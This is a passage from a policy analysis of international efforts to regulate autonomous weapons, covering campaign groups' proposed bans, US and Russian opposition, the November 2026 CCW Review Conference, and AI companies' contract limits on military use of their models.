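These rules would not remove the need for limits on use. The anti-tank weapon that mistakes 30 per cent of bulldozers for tanks targets only objects that are military by nature, so the ICRC's two additions would permit both the night mission in open country and the disastrous one beside the building site. Only a rule about where and when the weapon may be used would permit the first and forbid the second. The rule on people would also allow a weapon to destroy a tank with four soldiers inside, but not to target one soldier standing beside it. This makes sense as a way to protect soldiers who surrender and civilians who look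 like soldiers, but it makes less sense if the aim is to stop machines from killing people, since the weapon would still kill the crew.

The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The draft's clause on effects is similar, but it applies to the circumstances of each use, whereas the ICRC would keep some designs out of service entirely.

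Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls for the same two prohibitions as the ICRC, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. It also wants positive duties to keep meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. In a statement to the expert group, Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to start from a broad definition, so that the rules could cover many systems without banning all of them.

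Human Rights Watch has moved in a similar direction. In 2016 it wanted a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It now asks for a ban on systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and for regulation of the rest. It still sees human control as the way to ensure that someone can judge each attack and answer for it. The word "inherently" helps it answer Wood's charge of a disguised ban, because a weapon that its users can bring under control is no longer forbidden unless it targets people. But the word leaves open how much control users can exercise. Wood would say that, by choosing the right mission, they can control nearly any weapon that does not learn in the field. Human Rights Watch would presumably want users to be able to exercise control in the attack itself.

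### Why the United States and Russia oppose binding rules

Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. According to Jurist, Russia had insisted in an earlier working paper that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against national defence interests.

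The United States is less dismissive of the talks. It wants experts to work out in more detail how existing law applies to these weapons, and it suggested holding more sessions each year and creating subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they meet their obligations. But it prefers non-binding norms to a treaty, partly because the technology and military practice are changing quickly.

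India raised a related concern when it warned against "stigmatization" of new technologies and pointed out that states face different security threats. Turkey does not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument. China has been more guarded and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing laws of war were not made for machines that select targets. Austria adds that without common rules, states will interpret the existing laws in many conflicting ways. Austria's point is a good answer to Russia's proposal that each state should decide what control requires, since a very permissive state could then declare itself compliant.

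The claim that existing law is enough is partly right, because an indiscriminate attack is unlawful whatever the weapon. But the law already forbade armies to attack civilians with mines, and states still found that they needed more specific rules. Whether autonomous weapons are similar depends on how armies use them, which Russia's argument does not address. The American argument about changing technology is stronger against rules that name particular sensors or types of software, but it counts little against a rule like the one on foreseeable effects, which would apply equally well to weapons not yet invented.

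### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty was growing when the conference began. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

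Two proposals would have committed states to negotiating a protocol, a binding treaty within the CCW, and they differed mainly in speed. A group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent that commitment. On 21 November, a day later than planned, the conference instead gave the expert group two years to draft an "instrument". The states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They can start negotiating the wording, but states that want strong rules may have to weaken them to get any text adopted, without knowing whether it will be legally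 binding.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), an unnamed diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. The diplomat's view seems the most accurate. A mandate to draft an instrument goes further than another two years of general discussion, but any state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

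Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as groups of willing states did for mines and cluster munitions after losing patience with consensus. Such a treaty could include the bans that the CCW text lacks. South Africa, South Korea and India all warned against splitting the talks, and the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. A treaty without them might still create a stigma and influence what companies make, as the mine ban did for years without the United States, Russia or China. But five members have left the mine ban because they feared Russia.

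### A supplier that set its own limits

A company can also restrict how armed forces use what it sells. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The terms excluded the use of Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop these exceptions and allow every lawful use.

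Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, so he did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. But he said that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

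Before Amodei published his refusal, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to a company dictating how it made operational decisions. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

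Judging by what they said, the two sides disagreed about who could decide which weapons the Pentagon should field, and hardly disagreed about which ones it should field that year. Amodei's limit restricted use, but his reason for it was a defect in the technology, so the limit could lapse once the models became reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit. But American law and policy do not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. "Lawful" use might therefore come to include what Parnell said the department did not want.

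OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the policy becomes looser, so does this restriction. OpenAI also said that it would provide the models only through the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. That limit is technical and does not depend on how the contract is interpreted, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in the cloud.
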